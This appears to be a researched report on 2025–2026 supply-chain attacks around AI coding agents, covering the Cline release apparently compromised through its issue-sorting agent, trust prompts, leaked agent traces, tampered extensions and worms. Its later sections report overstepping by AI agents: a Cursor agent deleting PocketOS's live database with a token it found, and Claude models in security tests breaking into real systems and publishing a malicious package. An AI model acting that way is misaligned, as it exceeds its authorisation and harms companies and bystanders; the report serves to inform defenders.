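At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open source AI agent. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline did not publish a clean version and revoke the right token until almost eight hours later. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

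LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The tool usually gets 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, which is consistent with that figure. But 4,000 downloads may not mean 4,000 developer machines, as the headline claims, because build servers also download packages and one machine can download the same version more than once.

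Cline calls the added software benign and found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed. OSV still classifies the release as malicious code in its vulnerability record, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026). That seems fair, since users received a second agent they had not asked for, with broad access to their machines. Someone with the same token could have published a credential stealer instead.

Nobody has proved that the attacker got the token through the issue-sorting agent. Khan calls the agent the most obvious path, and found failures in the nightly pipeline between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the result of a tampered cache. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* uses public GitHub records to report that a suspected attacker had opened and closed a series of test issues by 31 January. In the AI Incident Database, the attacker only "reportedly" used the agent. The timing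 makes this the most likely explanation, but LWN's headline and several other accounts state it as fact.

The underlying mistake is older than agents, and the Nx attack of August 2025 also began with a title that ran as a command, with no model involved. Programmers can reliably prevent that by keeping outside text separate from a script's commands. No equally reliable method stops a model from treating a title as an instruction, so it is safer to limit what the agent can do. Khan recommended letting Cline's agent read files and make a few necessary GitHub requests, but not run other commands or change files.

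Cline also stopped using the shared cache in its publishing pipelines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline has moved its npm releases to trusted publishing. Trusted publishing removes the kind of stored token the attacker used in February, but it doesn't remove the weakness behind the TanStack attack.

### The dispute over trusting a project

Coding agents normally ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Researchers and vendors disagree about how much a yes should allow. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Utevsky for the security company Adversa AI, describes tests of four command-line agents. All four could start connectors (MCP servers) defined in a project as soon as the user accepted the folder, so a malicious project could run code with the user's full access after one key press. The tests used connectors rather than the start-up hooks that the worms planted,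 but Anthropic treats a yes as covering all of a project's settings.

| Agent | Prompt mentions connectors | Prompt lists them | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Anthropic declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, the company holds that a user who trusts a folder has consented to the use of everything inside it. A practical argument for this position is that a project's tests and build scripts can also run any code, so a programmer who can't trust a project should only work on it in a sandbox anyway.

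Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. An older version of Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's connectors could run code, and let the user accept the project without them. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the user created the project or trusts it. The new prompt refers to what Claude Code can do with files in the folder, but a connector can read SSH keys and cloud credentials anywhere on the machine.

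Utevsky also finds the protections inconsistent. If a project's settings try to switch off approval for the agent's own actions, Claude Code shows a separate red warning that defaults to refusal. It shows no such warning for connectors, although they start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product, and that the warning is an added layer of defence in one of them.

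The researchers are right about consent, because many programmers open a project to find out whether they trust it. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the old convention of inspecting a project before running it. An agent that starts the project's programs as soon as the user accepts the folder gives the user little chance to do that.

A clearer prompt would still do little against a worm like Miasma, whose hooks arrived through real contributors' accounts in repositories that people had good reason to trust. Fogel and Carlsen-Phelan both write that the Claude Code hooks ran without a prompt, which fits Anthropic's account if the user had already accepted the folder. Users would often have done so when malware adds hooks to projects already on their machines. Utevsky proposes a separate approval for each new connector. A similar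 rule for hooks would help more here than a clearer first prompt, because users would have to approve again when a trusted project changed.

A trust prompt can't protect an automated build, because nobody is there to answer it. Utevsky found that Claude Code's official add-on for GitHub's build service skips the prompt and starts a project's connectors automatically. In a test on Adversa's own repository, a connector sent a planted secret to an outside address within seconds of the pipeline starting. If the pipeline runs on code that strangers propose, an attacker can include a malicious connector in that code.

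Anthropic had fixed three related problems before it declined to fix this one. In October 2025 it made connectors wait until the user had answered the trust question. In January 2026 it stopped project settings from redirecting the agent's traffic to an attacker, and in March it stopped them from skipping the trust question. Utevsky argues that Anthropic should review all the settings a project can control, instead of fixing each one after a report. Companies can already restrict Claude Code to hooks their administrators have approved.

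Utevsky lists no fixes from Google, Cursor or GitHub for their agents. Adversa compared those agents only after Anthropic had replied, and decided it could not report a convention shared by four products to each vendor as a bug. npm tokens help these worms spread, and by 2 June, according to Microsoft, GitHub had cancelled all those that could publish packages without a second factor.

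## Attacks on agent software, and the secrets agents store

Attackers can tamper with a coding agent because it is software. Programmers usually install one as an editor extension or a command-line program and then add connectors and other plug-ins, many of which update automatically. The agent also needs credentials of its own, and it copies other credentials into its records as it works. In October 2026 an attacker used such records to get into the systems of Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, and then sent malware to some of its users.

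### Where an agent's secrets collect

An agent has to log in to its maker's service, and many users also give it keys for models they pay for separately. VPNCentral's *Cursor extension flaw can expose developer API keys and session tokens* lists what a malicious extension could take from the Cursor editor, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic and the session token that keeps the user logged in. A thief can run up large bills with a model key and may be able to impersonate the user with a session token. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026) describes several serious flaws that exposed such credentials, some of which were still unfixed in April 2026.

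Some agents run on rented servers instead of the developer's machine, but they still need access to the code. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* describes a flaw in Cursor's cloud agent that let a hostile web page run code inside a session if the agent was using a browser. The attacker could then reach the project's files and any credentials or GitHub tokens available to that session, though a session usually has fewer credentials than a laptop holds. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026.

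Connectors need credentials too. According to SecurityBrief US, the documentation for MCP servers often recommends putting the credentials directly in a settings file, although safer methods exist.

Agent traces are probably the hardest of these stores to keep free of secrets. Suppose a programmer asks an agent why an app can't reach its database. The agent opens the project's settings, which contain the database password, and the harness adds the settings to the text it sends to the model. The trace now contains the password, although nobody typed it or chose to save it. If the agent's maker keeps the trace to train models, it also has a copy of the password, and so does any supplier it shares the trace with.

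Companies can use software to remove secrets from traces, but it will miss some. Many API keys have a recognisable format, but a password can be almost any string. GitGuardian could tie only 55.4% of the secrets it found on public GitHub in 2025 to a particular service. The software can also have bugs. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes one in LangSmith, a tool for recording what AI systems do. When a model's output arrived piece by piece, LangSmith recorded it even if it was set to hide output.

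Nobody has published a good count of the secrets in agents' records on developer machines. GitGuardian's analysis of the data stolen by the Shai-Hulud worm does not provide one, because the worm did not search agents' memory folders or editors' caches.

### From stored traces into Cursor's systems

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, traces the attack to Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran and trained models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had issued it for a storage area where Cursor shared data with the supplier. The attacker used the key to copy agent traces, most of them from 2025. The traces came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them.

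The key's read-only access to the data was a sensible limit, but it did not help here because a few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of the outside services that Cursor uses for its own work.

These services held archived source code, customer support emails, usage data and summaries of some users' conversations with the agent. They also held credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. Secrets often end up in such places. In GitGuardian's data on companies, 28% of incidents started entirely outside code repositories, in tools for chat, tickets and documents.

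Cursor has not explained whose credentials gave access to its internal services. A customer's API key would not normally give that access, which suggests that some of the traces came from Cursor's own employees using the product. If the credentials came from the 2025 traces, they still worked at least nine months later.

| What the attacker reached or distributed | Cursor's figure |
|---|---|
| Agent traces | Fewer than 0.05% of users |
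| API credentials in those traces | Less than 0.01% of customers |
| Credentials sent to the support team | None given |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | At most 5,000 users |

Cursor gives no totals, so the percentages don't show how many people were affected. If there were a million users, 0.05% would be 500 people. The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because one customer may be a company with many users. Only a small share of users lost data at this stage, but that is a poor guide to the harm to Cursor, because a few working credentials were enough to get inside.

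It is also unclear when the attacker got Cursor's key. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the public statements of the companies involved. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials and had reached secrets its customers stored with it. On 24 October, the attacker got into Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider, in an intrusion that affected more customer data. Either event could have exposed the key.

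If Fireworks lost the key by 6 October, a warning could have given Cursor up to 23 days to replace the credentials in the traces before the attacker used its store to spread malware. The warning might still have come too late to protect the traces themselves. Uber, another Fireworks customer, found that an attacker had read its data on 7 October, two days before Fireworks told it about the problem. Cursor says its own monitoring detected the intrusion, but does not say when Fireworks contacted it.

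The data taken from Uber included driver's licence details. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, also traced an exposure of its users' AI chats to Fireworks. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three cases, and Fireworks has not said how the attacker first got its internal credentials.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Cursor runs its own store for VS Code extensions, which gets them from Open VSX and serves them from a cache. On 29 October the attacker used a credential found in Cursor's internal data to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly in that cache. Open VSX never had the malware, so inspecting the extension there would not have revealed it.

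The tampered copies were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. They used the real extension's name and contained its code, with malicious code added in front. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware warned that anyone whose extension updated automatically could have received one. As with the poisoned Nx Console extension in May, users could be infected without making any decision.

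The malware tried to let the attacker log in to each machine remotely. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted keys, then tried to turn on the remote login service and connect to the attacker's server. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, explains that turning on the service requires administrator rights, which the extension did not have on most Mac and Windows machines. The attacker could not have logged in to those machines. Cursor also mentions errors in the malicious code.

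The operating system provided that protection, not the agent or the store. It would presumably have been weaker on a machine where remote login was already on, and it would have done little against an ordinary credential stealer, which can read the user's files without administrator rights. The attacker chose a method that needed more access than the extension had.

Even where remote login failed, the malware added the attacker's key and installed background programs that could remain after the user removed the extension. It also sent the attacker the machine's details and the names, but not the values, of settings that appeared to hold secrets. Paul McCarty, quoted by The Hacker News, notes that an attacker can tell from the names alone which cloud providers and build services a developer uses. By 30 October, researchers had seen no further malware arrive through the connection. Cursor had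 the attacker's server taken offline but still advised affected users to replace their credentials.

Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports a statement from Microsoft that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised and that it had not made the malicious package. Some reports said the official Claude Code extension had been compromised, which could suggest otherwise. Microsoft also said that its own extension store and the npm version of Claude Code were unaffected. Cursor says the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. Anthropic released a clean new version by the next day.

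In its first notice, Cursor named one malicious version and said there was no evidence that others were affected. It later added a second version, so a user who had checked only the version number on the first day might have wrongly felt safe.

The damage could have been much greater if the attacker had reached the system that releases the Cursor editor itself. Cursor keeps that code on a separate service, which the attacker never accessed, and none of the keys that sign its releases leaked. Cursor blocked the last attempt it saw, on 1 November, three days after the extension attack. By then it had begun replacing credentials across the company, and it later moved all its model traffic away from Fireworks.

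### The tampering with Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker planted instructions in Amazon Q's editor extension for the agent to destroy users' files. This attack also depended on a badly protected credential. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with more access than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source, and the release process automatically included that code in the next version.

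According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started. AWS had distributed the code to customers, and only the attacker's syntax error stopped it from calling Amazon Q's command-line agent.

In its original bulletin of 23 July, AWS described an attempted code change and said the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users." Two days later, AWS acknowledged in an update that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and remained in existing installations. Both versions are consistent with nobody having suffered damage, but a customer who read only the first could have missed that the code was on their machine.

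AWS replaced the token, withdrew the bad version and released a clean one. It told customers to stop using every copy of the bad version, including copies that other people had modified.

### A credential stealer in an agent's memory

Some agents use a separate memory service to recall facts from earlier sessions. In September 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes such a service. One was an npm plug-in for OpenClaw, the open source agent that an attacker had added to Cline's release in February. The other was MemoryOS, a Python package on PyPI.

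According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the security company SafeDep found that the attacker stole MemTensor's publishing tokens by pushing code changes that made its release pipelines leak them. A year earlier, attackers had stolen the same kind of stored token from Nx by a different route.

The malware, called sckit, looked for the usual cloud, GitHub, npm, PyPI and SSH credentials. It could receive instructions from the attacker, and it contained templates for adding itself to other packages and build pipelines, so it could have spread as a worm. As of 23 September, researchers did not know whether it had reached any packages beyond MemTensor's.

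The plug-in ran the malware when OpenClaw's gateway (the program that runs the agent) started, and again each time the agent recalled a memory. Blocking install scripts, as npm version 12 does by default, would not have prevented this. Like the start-up hooks that worms planted in projects, the plug-in gave the malware repeated chances to run.

During each recall, the plug-in passed the text of the user's request to the malware. A stealer that searches files would not normally see that text, which might contain a pasted password or a description of an unreleased product. StepSecurity noted that the plug-in runs inside a process that handles users' input and may have access to valuable credentials. The malware could benefit from this position even if the agent worked correctly.

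Three versions of the npm plug-in were malicious, and the two released between them were clean, so a user's exposure depended on which updates they received. By 23 September, PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS, but the malicious npm versions were still available. Researchers have not published a count of infected machines or stolen credentials.

### Secrets in connector settings

GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in the settings files of MCP connectors in 2025, the first full year after the protocol's release. For the secrets that still worked, it gave a breakdown by type.

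| Type of working secret | Share |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% |
| Login details for a PostgreSQL database | 14% |
| Firecrawl key (collects web pages) | 11.9% |
| Perplexity key (AI search) | 11.2% |
| Brave Search key | 11% |

The 24,008 secrets differ greatly in value. About a third are keys of the last three types, which a thief could use mainly to get web searches at the owner's expense, while database login details could give access to a company's data.

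It is also small compared with the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found in public GitHub commits that year. Even if all the connector secrets were among them, they would make up less than 0.1%. GitGuardian could not count secrets in settings files that stay on a laptop, where a credential stealer can still read them.

Agents' working folders can also leak secrets. In early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, then called Moltbot. One token exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another set of credentials gave full control of a financial technology company's servers.

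### Secrets in AI-assisted code

An agent can also leak a secret by writing it into code that the programmer then publishes. GitGuardian looked for such leaks in public GitHub commits that named Claude Code as a co-author. It reports that 3.2% of these commits leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The common claim that AI-assisted code leaks twice as many secrets comes from these figures.

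GitGuardian's 1.5% figure seems to be the number of secrets per commit, though GitGuardian describes it as the share of commits that contained a secret. Dividing its 28.65 million secrets by the year's 1.94 billion public commits gives about 15 secrets per 1,000 commits. The table gives all the rates in that form.

| Period in 2025 | Claude Code, secrets per 1,000 commits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
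| Whole year | 32 | 15 (all public commits) |
| August, the peak | 31 | About 13 (people alone) |
| December | 13 | About the same (people alone) |

GitGuardian's yearly rate for Claude Code is inconsistent with its monthly rates, because an average can't be higher than the highest month. December had a low rate and 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so the yearly average would have been about 26 per 1,000 even if every other month had matched the August peak. GitGuardian may have used different methods for the two sets of figures. Either way, the yearly average doesn't show that the gap had closed by December.

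GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. This is plausible, although the rate had already peaked in July and August. People who started using Claude Code later in the year may also have worked on different kinds of projects.

Commit size probably explains much of the earlier gap. From April, Claude Code commits were on average about twice as long as those by people alone, so they would contain about twice as many secrets even if the number of secrets per line were the same. GitGuardian is inconsistent about whether this difference lasted, saying both that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code commits remain consistently larger.

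Inexperience is another possible explanation. More than half of the active developers on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners may be more likely both to use an agent and to publish a password by mistake, and GitGuardian's comparison does not separate the effect of inexperience from that of using an agent. It would also count agent-written commits without the co-author label as the work of people alone. GitGuardian stresses that a developer decides what to publish and can ignore an agent's warning.

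Across all of public GitHub, new secrets rose by 34% in 2025 while commits rose by 42.7%, so new secrets per commit fell by about 6% in the year coding agents became common. GitHub's automatic blocking of some well-known types of secret may have helped. If agents added to the problem, they did so mainly by helping people publish more code.

More code still means more secrets for thieves to find, and a growing share of them are credentials for AI services. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these credentials in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, although they were only about 4% of all the secrets it found. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services that year.

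### Attackers targeted editor extensions before agents

Security specialists worried about editor extensions and other developer tools long before coding agents. Randall Degges of Snyk told Fortune (2025) that the supply chain "has always been a weak point" for software developers, and that the problem is more common now with AI tools. Snyk sells protection against these attacks, but his first point is hard to dispute. The Nx Console attack used an extension with no agent of its own and still led to the theft of GitHub's internal code.

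The tampered Claude Code extension did not depend on AI either. An attacker who could write to Cursor's cache could have replaced any popular extension there, and the malicious code would have run with the same access. Claude Code was a good target because many people use it. The Amazon Q attacker could already run code on users' machines, so they could have deleted files without calling an agent.

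Agents made more difference to the earlier part of the Cursor attack. Programs have long written secrets into logs and crash reports by accident, but an agent trace can include whole files and the output of commands from a long session. Companies can also train models on traces, which gives them a reason to keep traces that they don't have for most logs. That was why Cursor still had traces from 2025 and had put them where a supplier could read them.

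## What is done with stolen and found tokens

A stolen token works until somebody revokes it, which often took days in the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Attackers used that time to publish private code, break into cloud accounts and infect more packages. Coding agents also come across tokens while they work, and in a few documented cases an agent has used one to do something nobody asked for.

### How long leaked tokens kept working

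The best figures come from s1ngularity, the August 2025 attack whose malware posted each victim's tokens to a public GitHub repository. GitHub hid those repositories on the morning of 27 August. Anyone who had already copied the tokens could still use them, and Wiz checked the ones in its sample over the next few days.

| Time (2025) | GitHub tokens still working |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August | Almost 90% |
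| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| After GitHub's mass revocation of 29–30 August | About 5% |

If the sample is typical of the more than 1,700 victims, about 1,500 of their GitHub tokens still worked on 28 August. The share of tokens that still worked fell by only about ten percentage points over the next day and a half, which suggests that few victims were cancelling their own. Many didn't know they had been affected. GitHub then cancelled nearly all the remaining tokens within about a day.

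The npm tokens stayed valid longer. When Wiz published its analysis, after the mass revocation, almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens (over 40%) still worked. The analysis does not explain why GitHub, which owns npm, had left them active.

### Private code made public

In the second phase of s1ngularity, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed. The malware stole tokens from individual users, so one employee installing a malicious package could expose a company's code.

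Wiz found thousands of working credentials in these repositories. The coding agents that the malware used to search victims' disks had found fewer than 100. By this measure, the GitHub tokens, which the malware took without an agent's help, did far more damage than the agents' searches.

A third phase began on the evening of 31 August, after GitHub's revocation. The attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. They had therefore either kept access to at least two accounts or found a new way in.

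### From a GitHub token to cloud administrator

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes an attack on one victim of s1ngularity. An intruder that Google tracks as UNC6426 started with an employee's GitHub token and gained full control of the company's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated the case and does not name the company.

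1. On the first day, an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension. The extension triggered an update that ran the malware, which posted the employee's GitHub token publicly. Somebody used the token on the company's GitHub account later that day.
2. Two days after the theft, the intruder used a ready-made tool to search the company's build pipelines for secrets. This exposed the credentials of a service account, meaning an account that programs use.
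3. On the third day after the theft, the intruder used the service account to get temporary Amazon credentials. Those credentials carried far more permission than the pipeline needed, and the intruder used them to create a new administrator role.
4. As administrator, the intruder copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. The intruder also made all the company's internal GitHub repositories public.

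The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruder's access.

In the third step, the intruder exploited the company's use of short-lived credentials, which are meant to improve security. The company had set up its Amazon account to issue them to its GitHub pipelines, on the same principle as npm's trusted publishing. Anyone who controls the pipeline can request new credentials whenever the old ones expire, so the short lifetime did little to slow the intruder down.

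Google withholds the dates, but the name of the public repository that received the token matches the last version of the malware, which the attackers first uploaded at 00:37 UTC on 27 August. The intruder therefore probably became an administrator on 29 August or early on 30 August, around the time of GitHub's mass revocation. Cancelling the employee's token would not necessarily have helped by then, because the intruder already had the service account.

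In its timeline, Google partly attributes the theft of the employee's keys to AI. In the main text, it reports only that the malware used an AI tool on the machine to attempt a search. The intrusion began with the GitHub token, so it could have happened on a machine with no agent.

In another case from 2025, attackers stole several million dollars from a cryptocurrency organisation. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group with moderate confidence. A developer who thought they were joining an open source project downloaded a file, moved it to a work computer and ran the hostile code inside it. The attackers then entered the organisation's cloud account, probably using open sessions and stored credentials on that computer. They obtained a powerful pipeline token, found a database password and reset the passwords of several high-value accounts. The developer was using an AI-assisted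 code editor, but Google does not say whether an agent ran the file.

### The credential Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs, which makes open source software for monitoring computer systems, thought it had dealt with the TanStack attack of May 2026. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malware first ran on the company's build servers at 19:21 UTC on 11 May. That was about a minute after the first malicious TanStack versions appeared, so an automated build almost certainly installed one without anyone choosing to.

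The company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken. "We missed one," the review admits.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, 07:21 | First malicious commit with the missed credential | 60 |
| 14 May, 13:28 | Copying of repositories begins | 66 |
| 15 May, 20:57 | Attacker publishes a ransom demand | 98 |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Security team learns of the demand | 109 |
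| 16 May, 17:39 | Company confirms the compromise | 118 |

The attacker copied all of Grafana Labs' repositories and demanded a ransom. The company learned of the intrusion only from that demand, two days after the first malicious commit. It refused to pay, citing FBI guidance. An attacker who took the code without demanding money might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Grafana Labs' own timeline records malicious commits, which staff later reverted, so its statement that the attacker downloaded its code but did not alter it is too broad. Mandiant concluded more narrowly that there was no evidence of tampering in the company's public code or in the production code that reaches users. Grafana Labs also found no access to customers' production systems, although the copied repositories contained some business contacts' names and email addresses.

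The clean-up took far more work than replacing one more credential would have. Grafana Labs froze all non-critical code changes for eight days, scanned 1,200 repositories and audited 280 applications connected to its GitHub account. In one critical repository, its engineers did 2,300 reviews to look for unauthorised changes.

This case shows how hard it is to list everything a credential stealer could have reached, although no account of it involves a coding agent or a developer's laptop. A developer machine used by several agents and connectors has more credentials to list.

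### How the 2025 worms spread

The Shai-Hulud worms used stolen tokens to spread. Suppose a programmer who maintains a charting package installs an infected dependency. The worm finds the programmer's npm token, looks up which packages the token can publish, and releases an infected version of each. When other maintainers install the charting package, the worm does the same with their tokens.

A simple estimate shows when such a worm grows. Suppose m machines install an infected package before the registry removes it, a share p of them hold a token that can publish, and each of those tokens covers k packages that are still clean. Each infected package then leads to about

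m × p × k

new ones, and the worm spreads as long as that number stays above one. With 200 machines, one publishing token per hundred machines and three packages per token, each infected package produces six more. If the registry removed the package in a sixth of the time, only about 33 machines would install it and the worm would barely keep going. Real outbreaks are less regular, because a single very popular package can matter more than hundreds of obscure ones.

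The first worm appeared on 16 September 2025, three weeks after s1ngularity. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) reports that researchers believe the same group released it, using tokens stolen in s1ngularity that victims had not replaced. This is plausible, since Wiz had counted almost 100 working npm tokens. But the worm could also have started from tokens stolen by GhostActions, a separate campaign that took more than 3,000 secrets, some of them npm tokens, in early September.

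The worm also used its victims' GitHub access to add automated jobs that collected secrets from their repositories. Like the s1ngularity attackers, it also made victims' private repositories public.

Datadog Security Labs counts more than 500 compromised npm packages across three attacks. Eight were Nx's, and more than 18 came from a phishing attack on the maintainer of the popular packages debug and chalk, which leaves roughly 470 for the worm. The number of downloads is a poor guide to how much harm an attack does. People downloaded the malicious versions of debug, chalk and the related packages more than 2.5 million times, yet the attackers reportedly made only about $500, because that malware tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments and did not collect tokens.

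GitGuardian analysed the data stolen by the second worm, in November 2025. The worm had taken secrets from almost 7,000 machines, and about 11% of the distinct secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them, compared with about half of those from s1ngularity. The tests may have come at different points after each theft, so the difference doesn't show that victims had become faster at replacing secrets. Most of the machines were build servers, where a worm can keep spreading when no programmer is working.

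### Shai-Hulud in late 2026

The Shai-Hulud worm family was still spreading in October 2026, after the spring waves that planted start-up hooks in projects. In August, a variant called ChainDrop compromised hundreds of npm packages. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) connects ChainDrop to an attack on Tensorlake, a cloud service whose npm package lets programmers build applications on it.

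Someone added malicious files to Tensorlake's main source code under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. Unlike at TanStack, the files were in the main source code for a day before the project's own release pipeline published the infected version, so a second person reviewing changes might have caught them.

The malware collected the usual npm, GitHub, cloud and SSH credentials, along with settings for Claude, Cursor and three other AI coding tools. According to the security company Socket, it could look up the packages a victim could publish and release infected versions with provenance attached. It also added start-up hooks for Claude Code and VS Code to repositories it could reach.

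If the victim cancelled the stolen GitHub token, this version of the malware would run more code from the attacker, which The Hacker News describes as probably destructive. Some earlier versions also reacted to cancellation. GitHub can't clean thousands of people's machines before it cancels their tokens, so a mass cancellation like the one in August 2025 could now cause some victims to lose their files.

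### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent found a token on a developer's machine and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the deletion took nine seconds.

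The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it took a token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also gave full access to the company's Railway account.

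Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that Railway's system accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a build pipeline. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but there was no such delay for a program using a token.

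The two accounts disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one limited to a single project and environment, though he accepts that Railway did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab mentions no simple token limited to managing domains, so Crane's complaint is still partly justified.

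They also describe different points in the recovery. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old and car rental customers were arriving for bookings that no longer existed. Railway later recovered all the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made with a token.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its safety rules. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action. The rule the agent quoted was about git, the program that tracks changes to code, so it did not clearly cover deleting a database. A limit on the token would have blocked the deletion whether or not the model applied the rule correctly.

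A programmer could have made the same mistake with the same token. But it seems less likely that a programmer stuck on a login problem in a test system would search unrelated files for another credential and delete something with it before asking a colleague. There are no figures on how often agents or people do this.

### Agents that used credentials during security tests

More extreme cases, though not attacks on developer machines, come from tests in which testers had told a model to attack something. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models were supposed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration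 mistake had left them connected, and they ran without the safeguards that come with released models.

In the incident most relevant to tokens, Claude Mythos 5 got online, tried to use credentials for payment services, and then published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Willison (2026) notes that this company routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware, and that other automated scanners got the package removed about an hour after it appeared.

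This was in effect a small supply-chain attack that a model carried out from start to finish. It followed the same sequence as the human campaigns, from a malicious package to a leaked credential to a private system.

Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September 2026 it revised that view and described two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

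The experiments support the revision for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points within the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it responded better than Mythos 5 and went ahead much less often.

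In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for an attack. That is reasonable for the malicious package, which made sense only in a hacking exercise. It is less reassuring about credentials, because PocketOS had asked its agent for routine work, and Anthropic had already seen Claude Mythos Preview search running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic also found that the checks in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. Anthropic is judging its own models, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation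 group, access to investigate.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools. The published accounts do not establish that the tool was a coding agent.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several fake interviews, they sent this engineer a coding test that contained malware.

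On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. The first thefts took four minutes, but according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), cryptocurrency was still leaving the exchange almost four hours later. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of it had been frozen or intercepted.

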